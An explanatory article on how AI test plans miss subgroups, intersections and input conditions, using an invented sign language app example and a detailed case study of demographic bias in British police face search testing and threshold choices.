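# Finding Missing Groups and Untested Input Conditions in AI Test Plans

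## What a test plan covers and how it can leave people out

A test plan specifies what a product's makers will test it on, under which conditions and settings, and what result counts as a pass. For a machine-learning product, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, the plan determines which people and situations the makers check before release. If the plan leaves people out, nobody knows before release how well the product will work for them.

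Every test plan omits something. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2022), the first part of the international software testing standard 29119, gives the example of a program that takes two 64-bit numbers, which would need 2<sup>128</sup> tests to cover every possible input. Testers therefore try only a sample of inputs. A video of a person moving their hands has far more possible variations than two numbers do, so a sample covers a smaller share of them. It then matters a good deal whether the omissions are random or affect the same people each time.

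The example is a sign language recognition app, and all its figures are invented. The user signs a word to a phone camera. A model returns its best guess at the word and a score between 0 and 1. If the score is high enough, the app displays the word. Otherwise, it prompts the user to sign again.

The test plan for this app has to specify four things. The test data are recordings of people signing known words. The metric, or measure of success, is accuracy, which is the share of signs for which the app gives the right word. The operating threshold is the score above which the app displays a word in use, such as 0.8. The pass mark is the result the app must reach before release, such as 94% accuracy. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) describe in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* how machine-learning researchers usually specify only the metric and the data. A product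 that acts on scores also needs a threshold.

A subgroup is a set of people who share one or more characteristics, such as signers over 70. An intersection is a subgroup defined by two or more characteristics at once, such as left-handed signers over 70. An input condition is a property of the recording rather than the person, such as lighting, speed or camera angle. A factor is anything that varies in the person or the recording, and its levels are the values that the plan distinguishes. Lighting, for example, might have the levels bright, indoor and dim. A cell is one combination of levels, such as dim light with fast signing. Coverage is the extent to which the test data contain enough cases of each group, condition or combination.

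### How an average passes while a group fails

Suppose the app is 96% accurate for 95% of its users and 60% accurate for the other 5%. A test with 2,000 signs in the same proportions would give these counts.

| | Signs tested | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group (95%) | 1,900 | 1,824 | 76 | 96% |
| Smaller group (5%) | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 1,884 | 116 | 94.2% |

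The overall figure is 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 60% = 94.2%, so the app passes. The smaller group accounts for 5% of the signs but more than a third of the errors. Its lower accuracy reduces the average by only 1.8 points, because the reduction is the gap between the groups (36 points) multiplied by the smaller group's share (0.05). With a pass mark of 94%, the app would still pass if its accuracy for this group were as low as 56%. If the group made up 1% of users, the app could get every one of their signs wrong and still score 95.0% overall. If the team had recorded nobody from the smaller group, the reported figure would have risen to 96%.

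The remedy is a disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for each group. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the example of a system that is right on all 90 data points from one group and wrong on all 10 from another, for an overall accuracy of 90%. They add that reporting results by one characteristic at a time can also hide failures. In the 2018 Gender Shades study, for example, three commercial programs that guessed gender from a photograph made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall.

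Researchers were slow to start reporting results separately by group. Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on computer vision and language processing. Few gave separate figures by group, and none included a fairness analysis. Hutchinson and colleagues also point out that standard benchmarks weight every test item equally, which favours whatever is common in the data.

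### Four kinds of gap

Reporting results by group only helps with groups that are in the data. A group can be missing in several ways, and a team that fixes one gap may then find another.

Suppose the app's first plan lists two factors, age and lighting, and nobody thought of signing speed. The volunteers worked through a word list one careful sign at a time, but fluent signers in conversation go much faster. Counting the recordings will not reveal this gap, because they have no label for speed and so no table of the data has an empty row for fast signing. Somebody who knows how people sign has to raise it, or the team has to work it out later from the app's errors.

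Age is on the list, but with only two levels, 18 to 39 and 40 to 69, because those were the ages of the people who volunteered. The plan therefore includes no signers aged 70 or older. A reviewer who checks only the list of factors will see "age" and miss this gap, so the reviewer needs to compare the levels with the people who will use the app.

The team now recruits 20 signers over 70 from a Deaf club and films 12 in the garden and 8 indoors. The table counts people, and the team films each person in only one kind of light.

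| Age | Bright | Indoor | Dim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 140 |
| 40–69 | 45 | 40 | 25 | 110 |
| Over 70 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 117 | 98 | 55 | 270 |

Every row and column total is above zero. The data include older signers and dim light, but no older signer in dim light. If the app handles each well enough alone but fails when they occur together, this test cannot detect the failure.

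So the team goes back and films three older signers in the evening, but three people are too few to reliably reveal a problem. If the app failed one in four older signers in dim light, it would still work for all three about 42% of the time, assuming they were picked at random. Cells this small are hard to avoid because each added condition multiplies the number of cells. Three age bands, three kinds of light, three speeds and two dominant hands make 54 cells, so 270 people spread evenly over them come to five each. Established datasets have the same weakness. Barocas and colleagues report that darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of one face dataset that the Gender Shades researchers examined and 4.4% of another, and that the researchers ended up building their own.

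### The right people at the wrong setting

A plan can include everyone and still mislead if the team tests the app at a setting that users will never have. Suppose the testers count a sign as right whenever the model's best guess is right, whatever its score. The app gets 95 signs in 100 right for younger signers and 90 in 100 for signers over 70, and few teams would delay a release over that gap. But the released app displays a word only when the score is above 0.8. If 90 of the 95 correct guesses for younger signers score that high, but only 55 of the 90 for older signers do, older users see the right word for only 55 signs in 100. Hutchinson and colleagues trace this sort of mismatch to a difference in purpose: researchers who compare learning methods sometimes study raw scores with no threshold, whereas applications often use a threshold to turn scores into decisions.

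### What "edge case" means

Programmers use "edge case" for an input at the limit of what their software should handle. ISO/IEC/IEEE have more exact terms. An equivalence partition is a class of inputs that the tester expects the software to treat alike, so one or a few can stand for all. Boundary value analysis places tests at the edges of such classes. For a form that accepts ages 18 to 120, a tester would try 17, 18, 120 and 121. The tester can choose these values because the form's limits are written down, but nobody has written down the speed at which the sign language model begins to fail. Treating "adult signers" as one partition also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the model handles them all alike.

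In an AI test plan, an edge case is better understood as a condition, or a combination of conditions, that is rare across the whole population. Such a condition can still be constant for some people. Suppose one signer in 100 has the use of only one hand and always signs one-handed, while everyone else does so for 1% of their signs, when they are holding a bag or a child. One-handed signing then makes up about 2% of all signs, so a team that ranks conditions by frequency will put it near the bottom of the list. If the app fails on half of one-handed signs, it fails on one sign in 200 for most users but on half of all signs for those who have the use of only one hand.

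### The choices behind a disaggregated evaluation

A team that decides to report results by group still has most of the evaluation to design. Barocas and colleagues describe eleven choices that anyone designing such an evaluation has to make.

| Choice | What there is to decide |
|---|---|
| Goal | Show that a difference exists, or look for its cause; study particular past users, or users in general; confirm a hypothesis, or explore |
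| Who evaluates | The developers, outsiders, or both together |
| When | Before release or after it |
| What | The whole system or its components |
| Where | In a laboratory or where people use the system |
| Factors and groups | Which ones, and whether to use social categories (race, gender) or observable properties (skin tone, hairstyle) |
| Additional factors | How to account for other things that affect performance |
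| Dataset | Reuse one, scrape one, draw on data from actual use, or collect afresh |
| Metrics | Which errors to count, and whether to report absolute or relative differences |
| Analysis | Compare plain figures, or use statistics that allow for chance |
| Transparency | How much to publish |

Some of these seemingly administrative choices determine whom the test leaves out. One is whether to test the whole system or its components separately. A program cannot identify a face that an earlier program failed to detect, so a team that tests identification only on detected faces will never see the detection failures. The sign language app probably has a similar first stage that finds the hands. If the team discards recordings in which that stage found no hands, its error count will leave out the people for whom that stage fails.

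How a team treats additional factors matters as much. It can let lighting vary as it does in real use, which takes little effort, but if older signers happen to record in darker rooms, the team may be unable to separate the effects of lighting and age. It can hold lighting constant, which avoids that problem but hides any failure that occurs only in other light. For example, Barocas and colleagues note that poor light is known to harm face detection more for people with darker skin, and a test in good light alone will miss this. Or the team can test each group across a range of lighting, which is the most conclusive option but needs the most data.

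Collecting new data gives the most control over what a test covers, but it costs the most, and the collection method can exclude people. Barocas and colleagues cite research in which many people with disabilities could not record and upload samples that could have improved a system for them.

Barocas and colleagues support the eleven choices with argument and published cases, using face recognition as the running example. They did not measure whether teams that work through the choices find more failures. They also regard most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory, meaning that the evaluations can raise a suspicion but were not designed to confirm it or rule it out.

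### From the plan to the single test case

The level below the test plan is the test case, which ISO/IEC/IEEE define as a set of preconditions, inputs and expected results. The tester runs the test case, records the actual result, and compares it with the expected one. The documentation part of the series defines the test result as the verdict of pass or fail (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2021). ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a technical specification from November 2025, gives requirements and guidance for applying the series to AI systems.

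*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) adapts this structure to fairness. Its framework, CAFFE, tests chatbots for counterfactual fairness, which requires that an answer not change when only the group named in the question changes. The middle column below gives CAFFE's version of the main fields, and the last column shows how they might look for the sign language app.

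| Field | CAFFE | Sign language app |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the user wants, such as an answer to a neutral question | Recognise the sign for "doctor" |
| Preconditions | The conversation so far | Signer over 70, dim room |
| Input | Two prompts that differ only in the group named | Recordings of the sign |
| Expected result | A minimum similarity between the two answers | A minimum accuracy for this cell |
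| Actual result | The measured similarity | The measured accuracy |
| Environment | Model version and settings | Phone, app version, operating threshold |

In CAFFE's worked example, the tester sets a pass mark of 0.7 for the similarity between answers and starts from an empty conversation with GPT-4o mini. CAFFE then generates paired questions, such as how emotional sensitivity affects gay men's lives and how it affects straight men's. The answers score below 0.7, so the test fails.

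Writing the fields out forces a tester to record details that might otherwise be left out, such as the operating threshold, but the verdicts can still depend heavily on how similarity is measured. At a stricter pass mark of 0.9, Parziale and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini failed 75% of 10,858 paired tests under one similarity measure and no more than about 6% under another. They adopted the measure that flagged the most failures. This shows that the measure is sensitive, but not that it is correct, and they accept that two answers can differ without either being unfair. Their comparison with an earlier tool, METAL, has the same problem. When Llama 2 was tested on detecting toxic text, their tool, CAFFE, reported a failure rate of about 0.94 and METAL reported 0.32, but there was no independent count of unfair answers to show which rate was more accurate.

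The form does not supply the groups either. CAFFE takes its groups from an existing collection of 1,508 sentence pairs in nine categories, including race, age, religion and disability. Regional dialect is not one of the nine, so a tester who cares about it has to add it by hand. Parziale and colleagues measure what they call bias coverage, but this measure tracks how varied the wording of the prompts is, and a thousand well-varied prompts can all concern the same few groups. The general ISO/IEC/IEEE standard has a similar limitation. It defines test coverage as the percentage of *specified* items that the tests have exercised, so a plan that never mentions signing speed can reach 100%.

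## How an untested group ends up with worse outcomes: police face search in Britain

British police have been able to search a national database by face since 2013, and they switched to a new algorithm in 2021. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published a detailed test of that algorithm in December 2025. At one setting, a search for a woman who was not in the database wrongly returned someone else about one time in ten if she was Black and about one time in a thousand if she was white.

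The system is part of the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. An officer who has a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, submits it as a "probe" image. An algorithm from the company Cognitec compares the probe with the stored faces and gives each a similarity score. The officer receives a list of the closest faces, excluding any that score below the operating threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

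### How the laboratory tested the search

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran the test for the Home Office. It reused photographs that London's Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to test another company's algorithm. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the design in detail. The photographs show 401 volunteers, who were actors and extras from agencies, plus police cadets under 18. The 3,914 images are custody-style portraits, phone pictures, ordinary camera pictures and selfies.

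The laboratory put one portrait of each volunteer into a reference database with about 180,000 real custody photographs. The custody photographs came in equal numbers, about 30,000 each, from Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The laboratory then ran two sets of searches.

For the first set, the volunteer's portrait was in the database, and the laboratory counted how often the software found it. With no threshold, the right person was the top result in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. One of the three exceptions was a selfie of a Black man that the software could not process. The laboratory counted this as a search that returned nobody, so the failure stayed in the results.

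For the second set, which had 3,914 searches, the laboratory removed the volunteer's own portrait. Any face that scored above the threshold was therefore the wrong person, and the false positive rate is the share of searches that returned such a face. A plan with only the first set and no threshold would have found near-perfect accuracy for every group, with almost no difference between them.

### Why two separate tables would have missed the problem

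These are the false positive rates at a threshold of 0.8. The right-hand column gives the rates by ethnicity alone, and the bottom row gives them by sex alone.

| | Women | Men | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| Everyone | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Someone with only the row and column totals would have seen no rate above 5.5%. If the test plan had allowed up to 6% for any listed group, the algorithm would have passed for both sexes and all three ethnic groups.

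The 9.9% does not show in the totals because each total averages Black women with people for whom the software made few errors. The volunteers included 60 Black women and 51 Black men, so the rate for Black volunteers is (60 × 9.9% + 51 × 0.4%) ÷ 111 = 5.5%. The rate for women averages the same 60 Black women with 53 Asian women at 3.0% and 82 white women at 0.1%. That gives 3.9%, close to the published 3.8%, which also includes eight women of mixed or other ethnicity.

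A reader also could not have worked out the missing cells from the totals. The rate for women was about 1.4 times the overall rate, so multiplying the 5.5% for Black volunteers by 1.4 gives an estimate of about 7.7% for Black women. The same method gives about 3.1% for Black men, nearly eight times the rate that the laboratory measured. Among Asian volunteers, men had a higher rate than women, the reverse of the overall pattern, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

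Black women were 15% of the volunteers. If the searches were spread evenly over the volunteers, Black women accounted for more than half of all false positives.

The existence of the gap is more certain than its exact size. The standard error for Black women was 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. A later section explains how many people each group needs for a more precise estimate. The often-repeated claim that Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as white women is even less certain. About 800 searches would have used white women's photographs, and at a rate of 0.1%, roughly one of them would have produced a false positive. One more or one fewer would greatly change the ratio but barely change the difference of almost ten percentage points.

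### How the threshold changes the gap

The difference between groups depends heavily on the setting.

| Threshold | Right person found (everyone) | False positives: everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
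| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

When the person in the probe image is not in the database, the top result is the face the software scores as most similar. If that lookalike scores above the threshold, the result is a false positive. In searches for Black women, the top lookalike scored above 0.8 in 9.9% of cases, above 0.85 in 1.2%, and never above 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 therefore removes about 88% of these errors. The software still gives Black women's lookalikes higher scores than white women's, but the scores rarely reach the new threshold, so officers rarely see those faces. The laboratory measured this difference but did not look for its cause.

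Testing only at a setting of 0.9 would have produced no false positives for anyone. Testing at 0.85 would have shown small differences between groups, which the laboratory judged not statistically significant. Under its criteria, a system is equitable if the variation between groups is not significant. A system can therefore qualify more easily in a small test, because a difference is less likely to reach significance with fewer volunteers.

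The stricter setting also makes the software miss more correct matches, and it does so more often for some groups than others. At 0.9, the software found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. For Black men the figure was 83.0%. The setting that removes the difference in false positives therefore creates a difference in missed matches. Which difference matters more is a question about fairness metrics, discussed later.

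### What this test plan left thin

The laboratory crossed ethnicity with sex and tried five thresholds, which is more than many evaluations do. Even so, its plan had several gaps.

Only 24 of the 401 volunteers were of mixed or other ethnicity, and the published results have no separate row for them. The laboratory chose to report on Asian, Black and white people because they are the largest groups in the population and in arrest records. The 180,000 custody photographs also came only from those three groups. A search of the real database can falsely match a person of mixed ethnicity, but the test included almost nobody of mixed ethnicity who could be falsely matched.

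Age had a similar problem. The oldest band ran from 42 to 76, grouping people in early middle age with people in their seventies. It had one of the lowest false positive rates, 0.1% at a threshold of 0.8. The laboratory did not break down the age results by ethnicity or sex, so there is no figure for older Black women or teenage Asian boys.

Police search with images from security cameras, dashcams, doorbells, phones and social media, and the test images were better than many of these. If a phone picture came out blurred or the volunteer's eyes were closed, the photographer took another. The laboratory cropped every picture so that the eyes were about 200 pixels apart. Lighting varied outside the custody portraits, and some volunteers wore hats or sunglasses, but every face was in focus. The laboratory warned that scores can shift with image quality and that the threshold might need adjusting.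 The 9.9% rate is therefore for good photographs, and it could be quite different for grainy stills.

Evidence from Scotland suggests that both the images police search with and the photographs they search against can be of poor quality. Police Scotland searched 3,813 probe images, from sources such as security cameras and crime scenes, against the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* covers the same review, which found that a sizeable portion of custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for face matching. The 2% in that title gives some idea of how far everyday searches are from the laboratory test, although it is not comparable with the laboratory's 99% because many people whom police search for have never been in custody.

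The test database held about 1% as many images as the real one. Every extra face is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold, so false positives could be more frequent in real searches at the same setting. The size of this effect is hard to predict because the real database has a different mix of people from the laboratory's six equal groups.

### Who is harmed by a false match

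Suppose a camera films a woman stealing from a shop. She has never been arrested, so her photograph is not in the database, and any match the software returns will be someone else. If it returns a woman whom police detained five years ago, that woman may become a suspect, while the thief is no worse off and may even benefit.

The harm therefore falls on people whose photographs the police already hold. Most of the people the software wrongly returns belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so searches for Black women mainly put other Black women at risk. In the test, volunteers stood in for the people police were looking for, and the 180,000 custody photographs represented the people at risk.

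The laboratory also estimated each group's share of the wrong top results if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 9% of the wrong top results, although they were only about 1% of arrests in the figures that the laboratory used. White men made up 29% of the wrong results and 69% of arrests. With equal numbers of searches for each group, the share for Black women had been 37%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. This is true of the overall make-up of the wrong results, but changing the mix does not reduce the risk to a Black woman in the database when police search for somebody who looks like her.

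### The reply that trained staff check every match

The Home Office's main answer is that no decision rests on the algorithm alone. A trained operator looks at the faces the software returns, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. Police must treat the match as intelligence rather than evidence, and must find other evidence before acting on it.

Such checks by human reviewers could catch many false matches, but the laboratory excluded them from its evaluation, so there is no figure showing how many wrong faces reviewers reject or whether they reject them equally often for every group. Their task is also harder than comparing two random strangers, because the software has already picked out the faces that look most alike.

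His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported on these searches in November 2026. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, the inspectors found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks, and that police did not always record their searches. Some forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so some of the people exposed to false matches should not have been in the database. The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp adds that blurred frames and bad angles reduce accuracy and make the bias worse, but it gives no measurement of either effect and does not attribute the point to the inspectors.

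Poor records make it difficult to say how many people have been harmed. By November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the database, according to documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across forces. Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match.

### The dispute over the threshold

The Home Office knew of the problem long before the public did. In *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones dated the laboratory's first findings to March 2024. Ministers learned of the bias that October, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, heard about the bias only in late November 2025. In the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology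 report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported from internal documents that police chiefs had meanwhile learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned any possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

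The forces' complaint is reasonable, because a search that returns nothing cannot help to identify an offender or a missing person. But the fall from 56% to 14% does not show that police lost useful leads. In the laboratory's test, even a move from 0.7 to 0.9 reduced the share of correct matches by only eight percentage points, while real searches lost three-quarters of their results. Either most of the lost results were wrong people and the stricter setting worked as intended, or true matches score much lower on everyday images than on the laboratory's clear ones and the setting removed good leads. To find out which, somebody would have to test each group on the kind of images that police use, and the plan did not include them.

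The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. The Home Office's summary gives a correct match rate of over 99% at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, the rate was 97.4% at 0.85 and reached 99% only at 0.8 and below. If the Home Office was quoting those results, police were using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was 9.9% or more. The inspectorate's figures also suggest a lower threshold. British police made 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, far above the 14% under the stricter setting.

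In another written answer in March 2026, Jones said that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces and has to balance fairness between groups against the need to find true matches. The Home Office issues no guidance on where to set it.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia, chosen through an open competition that took into account bidders' results in the Home Office's own test environment. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, which differs from Cognitec's, the software found the right person in all 3,513 searches and returned no wrong person for any group.

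Differences reappeared outside that range. At a looser threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 to 76. At a stricter threshold of 7,727, the software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. Fair results therefore depend on police choosing a suitable threshold and keeping to it, which they did not do in 2024.

This is good evidence that the new algorithm is better on clear photographs. It is weaker evidence about everyday searches, because the laboratory used the same sharp images of the same 401 volunteers, 24 of whom were of mixed or other ethnicity. If poor images lower the scores of true matches, the range in which the algorithm made no errors could narrow or disappear. The Home Office says police can use the algorithm at settings with no significant variation between groups, which is true for the people and images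 in the test.

In March 2026, Jones told Parliament that the government would invest £26 million in the new national system and that police would test it "in the coming months" before any decision on a wider rollout. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published that November, proposes a law on police use of face recognition and an independent body with the power to enforce standards.

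### Earlier and wider tests of the same kind

Testing face software on combinations of sex and skin colour goes back to Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested three gender-guessing programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's program was wrong for 20.3% of women and 22.4% of darker-skinned people, but for 34.7% of darker-skinned women. It was wrong for 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. The pattern is similar in police face search, although guessing gender is a different task from finding a person in a database.

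The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) extended this testing to face matching. In 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms and found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. In searches of a database of American police photographs, false positive rates were higher for African American women, although some algorithms showed little difference between groups. This pattern was therefore public two years before British police made their 2021 upgrade, and about four years before the Home Office commissioned its test of the Cognitec algorithm in winter 2023.

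More recent NIST figures indicate that high overall accuracy has not removed such gaps. According to CaraComp, which cites an article by the Federation of American Scientists, the system that ranked first in March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. A ratio that large can come from a very low rate for the men, and it does not show how often the women were wrongly matched. The British test could not have examined this group of women. If the Black women among the volunteers had the same spread of ages as everyone else, only about 15 of the 60 were 42 or older, and their results went into an age band that looked like one of the safest.

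## Drawing up the list of groups and conditions to test

The British test of police face search gave no error rate for older Black women because its plan did not combine age with ethnicity or sex. Every later step, from recruiting volunteers to counting cells, depends on the team's list of groups and conditions. Interviews with people who build and test AI products suggest that teams write this list mostly from their own experience and often find out what was missing only after release.

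### Why teams miss groups

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of how commercial teams deal with fairness. It drew on interviews with 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 companies and a survey of 267 practitioners. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) reports on teams trying to plan a disaggregated evaluation. The 33 participants came from 10 teams at three technology companies, and seven of the teams worked through two workshops based on the choices that Barocas and colleagues had set out.

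Teams in both studies usually began with what their own members could think of. One person told Holstein and colleagues that everyone on the team collected whatever might offend someone, and the team then tested for it. This method finds only problems that someone on the team has met or heard about. A developer of image captioning software described complaints that the product recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major ones from others. The developer knew what Beyoncé looked like, but nobody on the team could recognise the misidentified celebrities, so the team struggled to fix the problem even after learning about it.

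Some of the teams that Madaio and colleagues worked with considered collecting test data from their own company's employees. A scientist on one team pointed out that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us". If the sign language app's engineers took an evening course and filmed each other, their recordings would show only working-age people signing slowly and carefully.

Teams also tend to start with the best-known categories. A technical director told Holstein and colleagues that people think first of ethnicity and gender, although the groups that matter depend on the task. For software that marks essays, whether the writer is a native speaker may matter more. Of the survey respondents who answered the question, 62% said help identifying the relevant groups would be very or extremely useful.

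Teams also commonly start from the data they already have. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people with projects in 23 countries. Ten turned concerns about fairness into requirements by inspecting their data, and only two did so by consulting experts or other departments. Inspecting the data can reveal a group with few recordings, but not something that has no label, such as signing speed in the app's first plan. Eight of the 26 mentioned unbalanced or mislabelled data as an early concern, but only one, who had found no images from her own region, mentioned a gap in coverage.

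Cleaning the data can remove a group. One data scientist told Boufaied and colleagues that his team treated customers with incomes above 10 million dollars as outliers because it had too few examples to model them. Very rich customers may not need much protection, but the same step could do more harm elsewhere. If the sign language team discarded recordings much shorter than average, it would lose the fastest signers.

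#### Learning from complaints, and missing personal data

In the 2019 survey, 51% of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release, despite having run user studies. One reason is that user studies are small. A researcher who worked on chatbots told Holstein and colleagues that her team got 8 or 10 participants at a time. If a group makes up 5% of users, a random sample of 10 users will include nobody from it about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60).

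A team may think of a group to test but be unable to tell who belongs to it. Companies that make software for American schools are often not allowed to collect pupils' race or gender. Some know the make-up of a whole school, but one interviewee pointed out that the product might be used only by gifted pupils. Another team built a tool that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided not to use it because it was unreliable. Madaio and colleagues heard similar complaints about privacy rules, which protect users but leave testers without the demographic data they need. The sign language team has an easier task if it recruits volunteers, because it can ask them about themselves and explain why it is asking.

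#### Too little time

In the 2019 survey, 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said their team gave it none. One product manager told Madaio and colleagues that the team had to launch in many languages and regions at once and that anything slowing this down would cause tension. The researchers encouraged teams to continue planning in the two to six weeks between workshop sessions, but no team discussed the subject in that time.

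More recent interviews by Boufaied and colleagues suggest that little has changed. Sixteen of the 26 interviewees left fairness out of the decision when it competed with performance, usability or deadlines. Twelve had little or no way of evaluating fairness.

None of these studies used a random sample of the industry, and their samples were skewed in different directions. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had been in the news for bias, so their interviewees were probably more motivated than most. Boufaied and colleagues did not mention fairness when recruiting. Participants in both studies described unrepresentative data and pressure to deliver, so motivation alone does not seem to solve these problems.

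#### A team that built a sign language app

*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people at a large South American software company. The study covered four projects: an app that translates sign language into Portuguese text, and projects involving face recognition, language models for education, and simulations for the energy industry.

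The interviewees had thought about many kinds of people, and mentioned looking for volunteers of different ethnicities and skin tones and including people with reduced mobility. They had paid less attention to conditions. One said the team had not thoroughly tested how the model would react to extreme changes "such as large lighting variations", and three others described similar gaps. de Souza Santos and colleagues do not say which project each person worked on, so the lighting gap may not concern the sign language app. Any team that thinks of fairness only in terms of who the users are could easily overlook lighting, even though poor light can affect some people more than others.

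Most of the testing was improvised. Data scientists and programmers did most of it, and the company's specialist testers played only a small part. One person said there had not been time to test every variation of a scenario. Another said the team's lack of diversity had made some kinds of bias harder to identify.

### Population statistics and research on users

The easiest way to check a list is to compare it with figures for the people who will use the product. Only 7% of the sign language team's volunteers were over 70. If 20% of the expected users are over 70, the team had too few older volunteers.

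Such figures are useful for correcting the levels of a factor already on the list, but they seldom reveal a new factor. No census measures how fast people sign, for example. The figures can also describe the wrong population. Most people who lose their hearing in old age never learn to sign, so statistics on hearing loss would make signers look older than they are. A census that asks only for a person's main language will miss people who sign at home and speak at work.

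Ranking groups by size can also justify overlooking small ones. The police face search test, for example, reported no separate results for people of mixed ethnicity.

Research on how users differ can identify factors to test that censuses don't record. Linguists have long known that signing varies with region, age, schooling and the age at which a person learned to sign. They have also described Black ASL, a variety of American Sign Language (ASL) that developed in segregated schools for Black deaf children in the American South. Its signers more often use two hands for signs that other ASL signers make with one, and they tend to use more of the space around the body. A model trained on other signers might have trouble with both differences.

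However, linguists study differences that matter to people. Software can have trouble detecting hands in conditions that give a human viewer little difficulty, such as when a hand is in front of a face of the same colour or a sleeve covers the wrist. The team therefore also needs to read about what makes hands hard for software to detect.

### Complaints and incident records

A complaint is evidence of an actual failure, possibly one that nobody on the team would have imagined, but its cause can be hard to work out. Suppose a user writes that the app never understands her grandmother. The cause could be the grandmother's age, a tremor, the light in her kitchen, or a sign people used in her home town.

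A manager of a translation product told Holstein and colleagues that it would be much easier to get coworkers to act if someone could produce a hundred more examples of the same problem. Of the respondents who answered a question about tools for finding such examples, 62% said they would be very or extremely useful. The sign language team can make the complaints it receives easier to group by including questions on the form about lighting and which hand the person signs with, and letting users attach the recording.

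Without such details, a team can miss even a strong pattern. In the earlier worked example, 5% of users had about a third of the errors. If all users were equally likely to complain about an error, that 5% would also send about a third of the complaints, but the team would see this only if it knew who had complained.

People do not complain equally often, though. Some stop using the product instead. Others cannot use the complaints channel, a particular risk for a sign language app that takes complaints only by telephone or on a form in written English. Some never learn that anything went wrong, as may happen to a person whose photograph comes up by mistake in a police search.

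A new product has no complaints to study yet, but its makers can learn what has gone wrong in similar products from public collections such as the AI Incident Database. These collections gather reports of harm from AI systems, many of them from the news. They include only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so they contain more about famous products and dramatic harms than about an app that repeatedly asks an older man to sign again.

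### Workshops with affected people

Participants in the 2022 workshops wanted advice from people with direct experience of the harms they were trying to anticipate. Madaio and colleagues found that many teams spoke to users only to get feedback on a system they had already built, and seldom spoke to people who are affected by the system but do not use it.

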